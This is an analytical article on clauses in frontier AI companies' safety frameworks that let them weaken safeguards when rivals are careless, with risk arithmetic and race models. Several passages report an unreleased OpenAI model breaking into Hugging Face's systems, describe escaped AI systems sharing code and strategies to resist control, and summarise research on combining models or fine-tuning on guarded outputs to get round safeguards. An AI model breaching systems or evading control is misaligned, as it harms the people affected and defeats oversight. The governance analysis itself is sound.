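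The narrower version fits more easily with European rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats security measures separately from safety measures such as misuse filters. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to let a developer compare its security risks with those of open models, but it is less clear whether a developer may do the same for safety risks, as OpenAI's clause does.

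Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which was still the latest version it listed in July. The main changes made the framework stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes a new set of "tracked capability levels", which lead Google to assess and reduce a risk before a model reaches the threshold for the most severe harms. Google also raised its security standard for models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The framework still seems to include the premise about rivals. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, Google acknowledges in the current framework that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

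### Thresholds that already contain the comparison

OpenAI needs an explicit clause for lowering its safeguards because the baseline for its biological threshold is fixed at 2021. A rival's later release cannot move OpenAI's model back below that threshold, so OpenAI can adjust only the safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction works similarly, since METR's excerpts show that it measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI.

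Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with whatever else is available, so a competitor's release can change whether a model crosses the threshold.

Meta's framework, published in February 2025, takes this furthest. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophic scenario, such as a small group of unskilled people carrying out complex work with biological weapons. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta will stop developing such a model if it cannot reduce the risk.

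Suppose that one hypothetical developer, Birch, has already released its unprotected model, and another, Alder, still has to complete its month of outside testing before it can release an equally capable one.

If Alder has a clause like OpenAI's, it may shorten the testing, but it must first confirm what Birch's model can do and how poorly Birch protects it. Alder must also judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than Birch. If Alder instead has a threshold like Meta's, its model does not reach the critical level, because a novice could already build the weapon with Birch's model. Alder therefore has no requirement to relax and no change to announce.

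Under Meta's definition, whether a model is critical can depend on which developer finishes first. If Alder had finished before Birch, its model would have been critical, and Alder might have had to stop work on it. If the two developers released their models on the same day, each could argue that a novice would have built the weapon with the other's model anyway. On a literal reading, neither model would be critical, even though each would give novices a new way to build the weapon.

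Meta may not apply the definition so literally, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company uses it in practice. A model that does not meet the critical threshold still faces some safeguards, because Meta also has high and moderate levels, which depend on how much a model helps towards a scenario. But Meta promises to stop development only at the critical level.

Under its framework, also from February 2025, Microsoft considers other developers' open-weight models at a later stage, after it has tested its own model's capabilities. They form part of a broader assessment that helps decide whether the model's risk in a given area is low, medium, high or critical.

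A Microsoft model might, for example, give someone with a science degree meaningful help in making a known chemical weapon, which Microsoft would normally rate as high. If another company then released an open-weight model offering the same help, Microsoft's model would add much less to what was already available, and Microsoft could lower the model's rating even though it was just as capable as before. Because the rating informs the choice of safeguards, a competitor's release could lead to weaker ones without any exception to Microsoft's rules.

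Amazon's version is the hardest to interpret. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks cover models that provide material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues note that the existing tools might include other companies' models. If so, Amazon's baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, though competitors' models affect it much less if the phrase covers only search engines and similar tools.

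xAI is not among the six companies that Williams and colleagues identified. That does not make its framework stricter, because a developer needs an exception only if it has made a firm commitment. METR quotes xAI's description of its framework as setting out thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". If xAI wanted to respond to a careless rival by releasing a model with weaker safeguards, it would probably not need a clause to permit it.

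Many other developers have kept similar freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies describe important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Counting competitor clauses therefore understates how easily developers can respond to each other's behavior.

### No known use so far

No developer is known to have invoked a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues report no case up to October 2025. OpenAI has not mentioned its clause in its main public accounts of its most difficult release decision since then.

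Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, the company applied its stronger safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution while it was still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Nothing suggests that a rival had met the conditions for the exception in the policy's footnote.

OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that a model called Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. It held back its largest planned training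 run for longer. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI wrote of the "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger refusals, tighter monitoring and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. It concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, which is the ordinary test in OpenAI's framework. It did not cite any rival's model in support, as a company looking for a reason to relax its safeguards might have done. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

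This is some evidence that OpenAI does not invoke the clause whenever safeguards become burdensome. It is weak evidence of what the company would do if the clause clearly applied, because OpenAI did not claim that any rival had a Critical system with weaker safeguards.

The lack of known cases means even less for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because deciding that a model adds little to what is already available is a normal part of applying their thresholds. The public might see only a lower risk rating or a release with lighter safeguards, and could not tell how much a competitor's model had influenced the result.

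### The clauses side by side

Some of these exceptions have changed more than others since 2025. OpenAI's clause appears to still be in force as of December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations but called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The Critical threshold it applied to Astra in September was almost word for word the one in version 2 of the framework.

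OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. It has not said whether it will keep the competitor clause.

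Anthropic has replaced the policy that contained the footnote, and its current version is 3.4. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the wording of version 3.0, the latest version whose passages about competitors are quoted in full above. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on their late 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have revised during 2026 as new laws took effect. "None" means the passage about competitors contains no such requirement, although a general rule elsewhere in the framework may apply.

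| Developer and version | Trigger | Standard of proof | Limits on the change | Disclosure | Duties toward government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | Same capability area only; no meaningful rise in overall risk; still more protective than the rival | Announce the adjustment; share evidence of being more protective | None |
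| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Another actor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | None | None | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI; publish policy changes before they take effect | Press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Similarly capable models are publicly available with weaker security | None | Security levels only; no minimum | None | None |
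| Meta (February 2025) | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | None | No exception needed: the model is not critical | None | None |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Available tools, including open-weight models, already offer similar help | None | No exception needed: the model may get a lower risk rating | None | None |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Existing tools, possibly including rivals' models, already offer similar help | None | No exception needed: the model may not cross the threshold | None | None |
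| xAI (as listed in December 2025) | No comparison with rivals identified | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

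## The argument that matching a weaker rival adds little risk

Of the six developers that compare their models with competitors', only OpenAI and Anthropic give reasons for it in their frameworks, according to Williams and colleagues. Both appeal to marginal risk. OpenAI writes that a rival's poorly protected model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Anthropic expected that its own contribution to the danger would be small. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

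1. A rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards.
2. People who want to do harm will use that model.
3. Strong safeguards on our own model therefore prevent very little harm.
4. If we lower our safeguards to about the rival's level, the total risk will hardly rise.

This conclusion is only about risk. To act on it, a developer must also believe that safeguards that prevent very little harm are not worth keeping.

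### When the argument works

Take the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch again. Birch has published the weights of its model, which is as capable as Alder's and has no working safeguards. A hundred people want to use AI to build a weapon. All of them know about Birch's model and find it easy to run, so they all use it, and 4 succeed.

Alder's safeguards are excellent, but no attacker ever encounters them. They cost Alder money and frustrate honest biologists whose harmless questions the model refuses. If Alder removed them, 4 attackers would still succeed, and the biologists would get their answers. Alder could spend the savings on something that reduces the risk.

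Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on the total chance that AI will cause one. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they question using a competitor's model as the baseline. The developer would first have to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk would barely rise. The frameworks do not explain how to do any of this.

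### Judging a rival's model from outside

Developers find it hard to tell whether even their own models have passed a threshold, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. Estimates of a rival's model can differ by months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Suppose the leading models had passed some threshold seven months earlier. V4 would probably have passed it too by DeepSeek's estimate, but not by CAISI's. If CAISI was right, a competitor that relied on DeepSeek's estimate could lower its safeguards in response to a danger that did not yet exist.

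Closed models are even harder to assess. CAISI tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off when it compared them with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but a competitor would need the developer's help to do the same. Even a government evaluator may rely partly on a developer's own figures, as CAISI did in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The rival's safeguards are no easier to judge. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so a checklist of methods would not show which model is safer. For instance, one company might train its model to refuse while the other filters the model's answers. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed some, but it is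 unclear whether companies commonly use them.

Published test results are of limited help. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reviewed what leading developers disclose and found that they rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, use no standard methods, and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards on, readers can't tell whether a model that fails to help with a weapon lacks the ability or is stopped by its safeguards.

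A developer that overestimates a rival's model, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, may lower its own safeguards for no good reason. This matters much more than the opposite mistakes, which will lead the developer to keep its safeguards where they are. Competitive pressure encourages the more serious mistakes because lowering safeguards saves money.

Two careful developers could even lead each other to weaken their safeguards. Suppose Alder and a third developer, Cedar, each stop 95 of every 100 harmful attempts, but each can see only some of the other's safeguards and concludes that they stop 80. Each decides that the other is careless and weakens its own safeguards until they stop 81. Those weaker safeguards make both mistaken estimates nearly correct.

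### Whether attackers would switch

Even if Alder knew everything about Birch's model, it would still have to predict what attackers will do. For two equally capable models, Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same:

- Attackers know that the rival's model can help them.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

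Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, so an attacker may keep using a famous model when another would be more useful. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a web chatbot may struggle to run an open-weight model, which takes suitable hardware and some skill.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 30 of the 100 attackers use Birch's model, where 4 per cent of them succeed, and 70 use Alder's, where 1 per cent succeed. The expected number of successes is

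(30 × 0.04) + (70 × 0.01) = 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9

If Alder lowers its safeguards to Birch's level, 4 per cent of all 100 attackers, or 4, succeed. This more than doubles the number of successful attacks, even though an equally capable model with weaker safeguards was already on the market.

The result changes with the number of attackers who still use Alder's model:

| Attackers using Alder's model | Expected successes before the change | Expected successes after Alder matches Birch | Increase |
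|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.9 | 4 | 111% |
| 35 | 2.95 | 4 | 36% |
| 12 | 3.64 | 4 | 10% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | None |

In the last row, every attacker has already gone to Birch, which is the best case for the argument. If Alder counted any rise above 10 per cent as meaningful, it could match Birch only if at most 12 of the 100 attackers were still using its model. Some people whom Alder's safeguards stop will no doubt try Birch next, so fewer attackers may stay with Alder than start with it. But Alder can count only the requests it blocks, and it cannot see what the people who made them do afterwards.

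If attackers tend to start with the model they already use, more of them will start with the market leader's model than with an obscure one. The largest developers, which lose the most when a careless rival undercuts them, would then have the weakest case that their own safeguards make no difference.

The condition about combining models comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). On one harmful coding task, a well-guarded frontier model and a weaker open-weight model together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither managed more than about 3 per cent alone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also found that guarded models could greatly improve a weak model's performance on harmful biology questions. An attacker can keep some of the benefit even after losing access to the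 guarded model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning an open-weight model on a guarded model's outputs closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

A competitor clause like OpenAI's applies when the rival's model has passed the same threshold. These experiments paired a strong model with a much weaker one, so they do not quite test that condition. Two models with nearly the same abilities would probably add less to each other.

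Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the guarded model's safeguards reduced the attacker's gain but did not eliminate it. This is also a difficulty for people who want developers to keep their safeguards, since some harm got through while the safeguards were working. A developer could take that as more evidence that its safeguards achieve little, even though removing them would have given the attacker more.

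Step 2 of the argument does not apply to accidents. A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice or encourage a suicidal user, and the people it harms did not go looking for the least careful model. If Alder lowers its safeguards against such harms, it exposes its own users to risks that Birch's users already face. Most of these cases fall short of the mass harm that safety frameworks address, but loss of control, the most extreme danger in the frameworks, works in much the same way.

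### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control disaster, an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. This can happen without an attacker choosing which model to use, so each model is a separate source of risk, and Birch's recklessness does not reduce the risk from Alder's model.

Suppose Birch's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, and Alder's would have the same chance with equally weak safeguards. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one disaster happens is

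1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199

or 1.99 per cent, almost exactly double the risk from Birch alone. If Alder's current safeguards hold its own risk to 0.1 per cent, the total today is about 1.1 per cent. By matching Birch, Alder would raise it by more than four fifths.

Williams and colleagues point out that the total could be worse than this sum, because several escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behavior, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

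The total could also be lower. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and critic of marginal risk, concedes in *Marginal Risk is BS* that the risks are not independent, because all the developers use similar technology. If the danger came entirely from a flaw that both models shared, the two would fail together or not at all, and the total would stay at 1 per cent.

Krueger also accepts that a catastrophe can be overdetermined, meaning that a second cause adds nothing when the first is sufficient. A commenter on his post gave an example in which each of several developers has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent. A third raises it only to 89.28 per cent.

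The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor defence of the third developer, whose contribution is small only because the first two have already made disaster very likely. In the same example, the first developer alone accounts for 72 percentage points of the risk. When the individual risks are small, as most developers believe theirs to be, they overlap little and the total is close to their sum.

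OpenAI's clause applies the same terms to misuse and loss of control, and it covers every capability area for which OpenAI sets thresholds, including AI that improves itself. But for loss of control, OpenAI could not satisfy the clause's limit on overall risk by pointing out that attackers could use another model.

### How small increases add up

Suppose now that a developer gets everything right and lowers its safeguards only as far as will raise the total risk by 10 per cent. Four others then do the same, each measuring the increase from the level of risk it finds. After five such steps, the total risk is

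1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61

times what it was at the start. Every developer can truthfully say that it added only a tenth, but together they have raised the risk by 61 per cent.

Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". It arises because the baseline shifts as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when the baseline includes the models already available, each new model can look acceptably safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise warns that, for cyberattacks, such comparisons can gradually normalize intolerable risks.

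Krueger adds that a developer can make its marginal risk look as small as it likes by taking smaller steps. A company that releases a slightly riskier model every month never has to justify a large increase. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent a month, the total risk grows by about 10 per cent a month and more than triples within a year.

Standards can also fall suddenly. If one developer abandons its safeguards, several others may lower theirs at once to avoid falling behind, so that the least responsible company sets the industry's baseline. A developer could trigger this without being reckless. Meta, for example, weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which may incline it towards lighter safeguards. Other developers could then cite Meta's decision as a reason to lower their own.

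A fixed baseline would reveal a gradual build-up of risk. If each of the five developers in turn raised the risk by 10 per cent, but all measured it from the original level, the second would have to report a rise of 21 per cent instead of 10, and the fifth a rise of 61 per cent. OpenAI's biological threshold has a fixed baseline, but its competitor clause does not specify a starting point for judging whether the overall risk has meaningfully risen.

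### Staying "more protective" than the rival

OpenAI foresaw part of this problem and promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The promise does prevent one kind of race. Without it, Alder could respond to Birch's 4 per cent success rate by letting its own rise to 5 per cent, Birch could respond by going to 6, and so on. A developer that keeps the promise can never become the new weakest in the industry, and if every developer kept it, none would let its rate rise above Birch's 4 per cent.

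But the promise still lets a developer weaken its safeguards almost to the rival's level. In the example where 70 attackers use Alder's model, Alder could let their success rate rise from 1 to 3.9 per cent and still be more protective than Birch. The expected total number of successes would rise from 1.9 to 3.93, compared with 4 if Alder had matched Birch, so the promise would have prevented 0.07 of the 2.1 extra successes.

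The floor can also drop, because it is set by the company with the weakest safeguards in the industry, which may never have promised anything. If Cedar released a model with a success rate of 10 per cent, Alder could let its own rise to 9.9 per cent without breaking its promise.

Read honestly, the clause's limit on overall risk would forbid Alder's change, because doubling the number of successful attacks is surely a meaningful increase. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, may add another limit. It requires OpenAI to keep the risk that remains after safeguards within "acceptable levels". Birch's behavior cannot loosen that requirement unless OpenAI defines "acceptable" by comparison with its rivals.

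### Other industries and the courts

Companies in other safety-critical industries can rarely make this argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

European transport regulators use a form of marginal risk. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Because new systems are compared with good current practice, a careless newcomer would break the rule rather than lower the standard for everyone else.

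The closest precedent comes from research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, an overseer may consider the risk added by one more laboratory fairly low, while a new pathogen would bring new dangers. But these laboratories are strictly regulated, and an outside authority can judge the added risk, whereas under the competitor clauses the developer judges it alone.

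Krueger argues the opposite with an example about laboratories. He imagines one so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether its conduct becomes acceptable once it learns of a second laboratory that is just as careless. It plainly doesn't, since the first laboratory alone has about an 11 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and running both raises the chance to about 21 per cent if the risks are independent.

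Both examples are sound because they concern different dangers. Once several laboratories store a virus, keeping it out of one more does little to stop a thief, who can steal it from any of the others. But an accidental leak can start in any laboratory that has the virus, so each additional one adds to the danger. The argument for matching a weaker rival considers only the theft and misuse of AI, and leaves out accidents.

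The argument also departs from established risk management. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk and then reduces the risk until it meets them. A rival's carelessness might make the criteria harder to meet, but it would not justify abandoning them. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that some emerging safety practices in frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

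A developer that lowers its safeguards may also increase its legal liability. Williams and colleagues note that a company could hardly claim a harm was unforeseeable if it had recognized the risk, guarded against it and later weakened the protection. The announcement that OpenAI's clause requires would help a victim's lawyers prove that the harm was foreseeable.

Showing that the harm would have happened anyway might not help the company either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution. Courts in some jurisdictions reject this defence and hold every mine liable, because otherwise the victim could recover nothing.

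A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the catastrophe would not occur without the model, which is the same test of causation that those courts set aside. An AI developer might still win such a case. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, and a criminal's deliberate act would usually come between the developer's actions and the victim's harm, which was not so in the mines.

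### What the developers could answer

OpenAI could reply that most of these objections are to misusing the clause. If many attackers still rely on its model, or if a risk adds up instead of moving between models, lowering the safeguards would meaningfully increase overall risk, so the clause would not allow it. On this view, the clause covers only the rare case in which the argument works, and OpenAI should not be blamed for the others. This defense is weaker for Anthropic's old footnote and for Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks, none of which requires the developer to check the effect on overall risk.

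A bolder reply is that strict safeguards can increase the total risk by driving people to less protected models. Suppose Alder's refusals annoy customers and many switch to Birch, including 20 of Alder's 70 attackers. Alder now has 50 attackers with a 1 per cent success rate and Birch has 50 with a 4 per cent success rate, so the expected number of successes is 2.5. If Alder had loosened its safeguards slightly, raising its attackers' success rate to 1.5 per cent, and had kept all 70, the expected total would have been 2.25.

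This is the developers' best argument, because it shows that a looser safeguard can sometimes save lives. But it supports only a small loosening, not matching the rival. In this example, Alder does more harm than good once its success rate passes about 1.9 per cent, less than halfway to Birch's 4 per cent. Strictness may also have fewer drawbacks than the example assumes. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can protect a company when something goes wrong.

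The reply is most convincing for misuse when the rival's model is open-weight, because Alder could then confirm both what Birch's model can do and that its safeguards are weak. But attackers may also find open-weight models the hardest to switch to, so Alder could be confident about Birch's model and still not know how many of the 70 attackers would switch to it.

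## The assumption that one developer's restraint is futile

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever it could not protect them well enough. Footnote 17 of its policy allowed an exception if rivals were careless, but Anthropic is not known to have used it. Instead, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause even if others did not (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from a stricter set that it recommends for the entire industry.

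In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful will determine how fast AI advances. This goes further than the argument for matching a weaker rival, which applies only once the rival's dangerous model exists. Anthropic now argues that pausing could be useless even before then, because others would build the dangerous models anyway.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

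In its announcement, Anthropic concentrated on three other difficulties, one of which was telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, but that does not settle the question, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that is unsure about its own model will struggle to persuade rivals and governments to act on the danger.

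Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, some safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the theft of model weights, which said that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

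Anthropic chose to change its commitments openly. It could have defined its highest safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

None of these difficulties shows that a pause would be useless. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if it could not build a safeguard. To conclude that it should not have to stop, Anthropic also had to assume that stopping alone would do little good.

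Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. That position is hard to reconcile with the futility argument. If rivals would carry on and the total risk would stay the same, stopping would be just as useless then as now. Anthropic might still refuse on moral grounds to take part in something it expected to end in disaster, but that reason would not depend on what rivals did.

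### Four claims in one argument

The argument that the least careful would set the pace combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would continue at the same speed | They keep to their training and release schedules during another company's pause | They delay training or releases, with no separate reason of their own |
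| The pausing company would lose influence | It loses customers, staff or access to governments, and does not win them back | It resumes work with its position roughly intact |
| Its example would move nobody | Rivals and governments ignore the pause for a long time afterwards | Rivals copy it, or governments turn it into a rule |
| Total risk would not fall | Every danger the company avoids reappears at a rival | The company's own systems were a separate source of danger, or the delay gives safety research time to catch up |

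Only the last claim concerns the purpose of a safety plan. The other three support it but do not prove it. A company could lose influence, inspire nobody and fail to slow its rivals, and still reduce the chance of a loss-of-control disaster by not building a system that might cause one.

The phrase "least careful" also rests on an assumption about which developer would lead next. If the leading developer stops, the runner-up sets the pace and may be fairly careful. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings, the two companies closest to Anthropic on safety were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are also among its strongest competitors. The lowest-rated companies, Mistral and DeepSeek, would have to overtake both before they could set the pace.

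The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one is evidence against the third claim. Anthropic says some companies have also added filters like its own for bioweapons content. But these examples were easier to follow than a long pause would be. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards at a reasonable cost to its operations. A company could lose its lead during a long pause, so a rival that copied the filters might well refuse to pause.

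### What models of a race predict

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, which make it possible to see which of the four claims a conclusion depends on. One of the earliest is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

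skill − care

The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. The teams also differ in "enmity", which measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, losing to a careful rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are at full enmity, the leader has 0.1 more skill, and both know it. The leader can take at most 0.1 of care and keep its lead, because if it took any more, the other team could win by taking less. The chance of disaster is therefore 90 per cent. If the enmity is half as strong, the other team is less willing to cut its own care to win, so the leader can take 0.2.

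Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also increases as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

In this model neither team can bind itself in advance. If the leader could commit to complete care and the other team believed it, the other team could win with a care level of almost 0.9 and would have no reason to take less care. The chance of disaster would fall from 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

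The leader loses the race in this example, so the claim about losing influence is true, but the leader's restraint removes most of the danger. The leader may even be better off. If it values its own safe victory at 1 and its enmity is one half, it values a rival's safe victory at 0.5. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it restrains itself, compared with 0.2 if it races.

The promise works only if the other team believes it, so it is much less effective if the leader can rewrite it. A leader that was free to change its mind could win by taking slightly less care at the last moment. The other team would expect this and take less care first, and both would be back in the race.

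*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a more recent paper from the University of Chicago, also finds that commitment can help. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. All the firms may end up better off.

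Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also describe how the belief in futility can sustain a race that nobody wants. When there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI's arrival to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning is sound as long as the other firms keep racing, which they do because they reason the same way.

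#### How much one developer could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of restraint by a single developer. In its model, three developers each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a dangerous period. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that reaches the end of this period early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all three.

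When they race, each spends 50 per cent of its computing power on capability research. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real danger. The results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what will happen.

| Who slows down | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
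|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% each | 75% |
| One developer, to 10% | The other two choose 46% | 68% |
| One developer, almost to a halt (0.06%) | The other two choose 35% | 57% |
| All three, almost to a halt (0.06%) | 0.06% each | 6% |

Gan concludes that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all developers, about 27 per cent as much in the most extreme case. This supports Anthropic's view that one company cannot solve the problem alone. But one developer's restraint still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points in Gan's analysis, so it is far from futile.

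Most of that reduction does not depend on the rivals' reaction. Gan assumes that each developer contributes a third of the total hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H)

During the race H is 1.39, and if all three slow almost to a halt it is 0.06. If one developer slows and the other two do not react at all, H is

(0.06 + 1.39 + 1.39) ÷ 3 = 0.95

which gives a 61 per cent chance of catastrophe. So about 14 of the 18 points come from the restrained developer's own system, and only 4 from its rivals slowing down. Rivals could continue at exactly the same speed and the total risk would still fall.

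This result applies to loss of control, where each developer's system is a separate source of danger. Gan's model does not cover misuse, where one developer's restraint would achieve less if attackers could use a rival's system instead.

Rivals could also respond to restraint by speeding up. For a small slowdown by one of N equally placed developers, Gan finds that the others slow down only if

prize ÷ stake > N × (N − 2)

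where the stake is what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, and with four it is 8. In a crowded field, then, a small act of restraint is more likely to encourage the others to go faster. Gan's example has a ratio of exactly 3, so a very small slowdown there would produce no reaction, although the larger ones in the table do make rivals slow down.

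#### Leaders, followers and trust

A leading developer may have a further reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, the leader gets a certain distance ahead and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races the whole time.

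A leading developer's pause can be worthwhile even if its rival does not slow down, because a rival that is still behind does not add to the danger. A developer six months ahead could spend those six months on safety work before anyone else reached its level, though it would lose its lead.

Such a pause is not always in the leader's interest. If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If the risk is high, pausing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that resumes racing can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

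Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and adjust, so information lets a firm see that its rival has paused.

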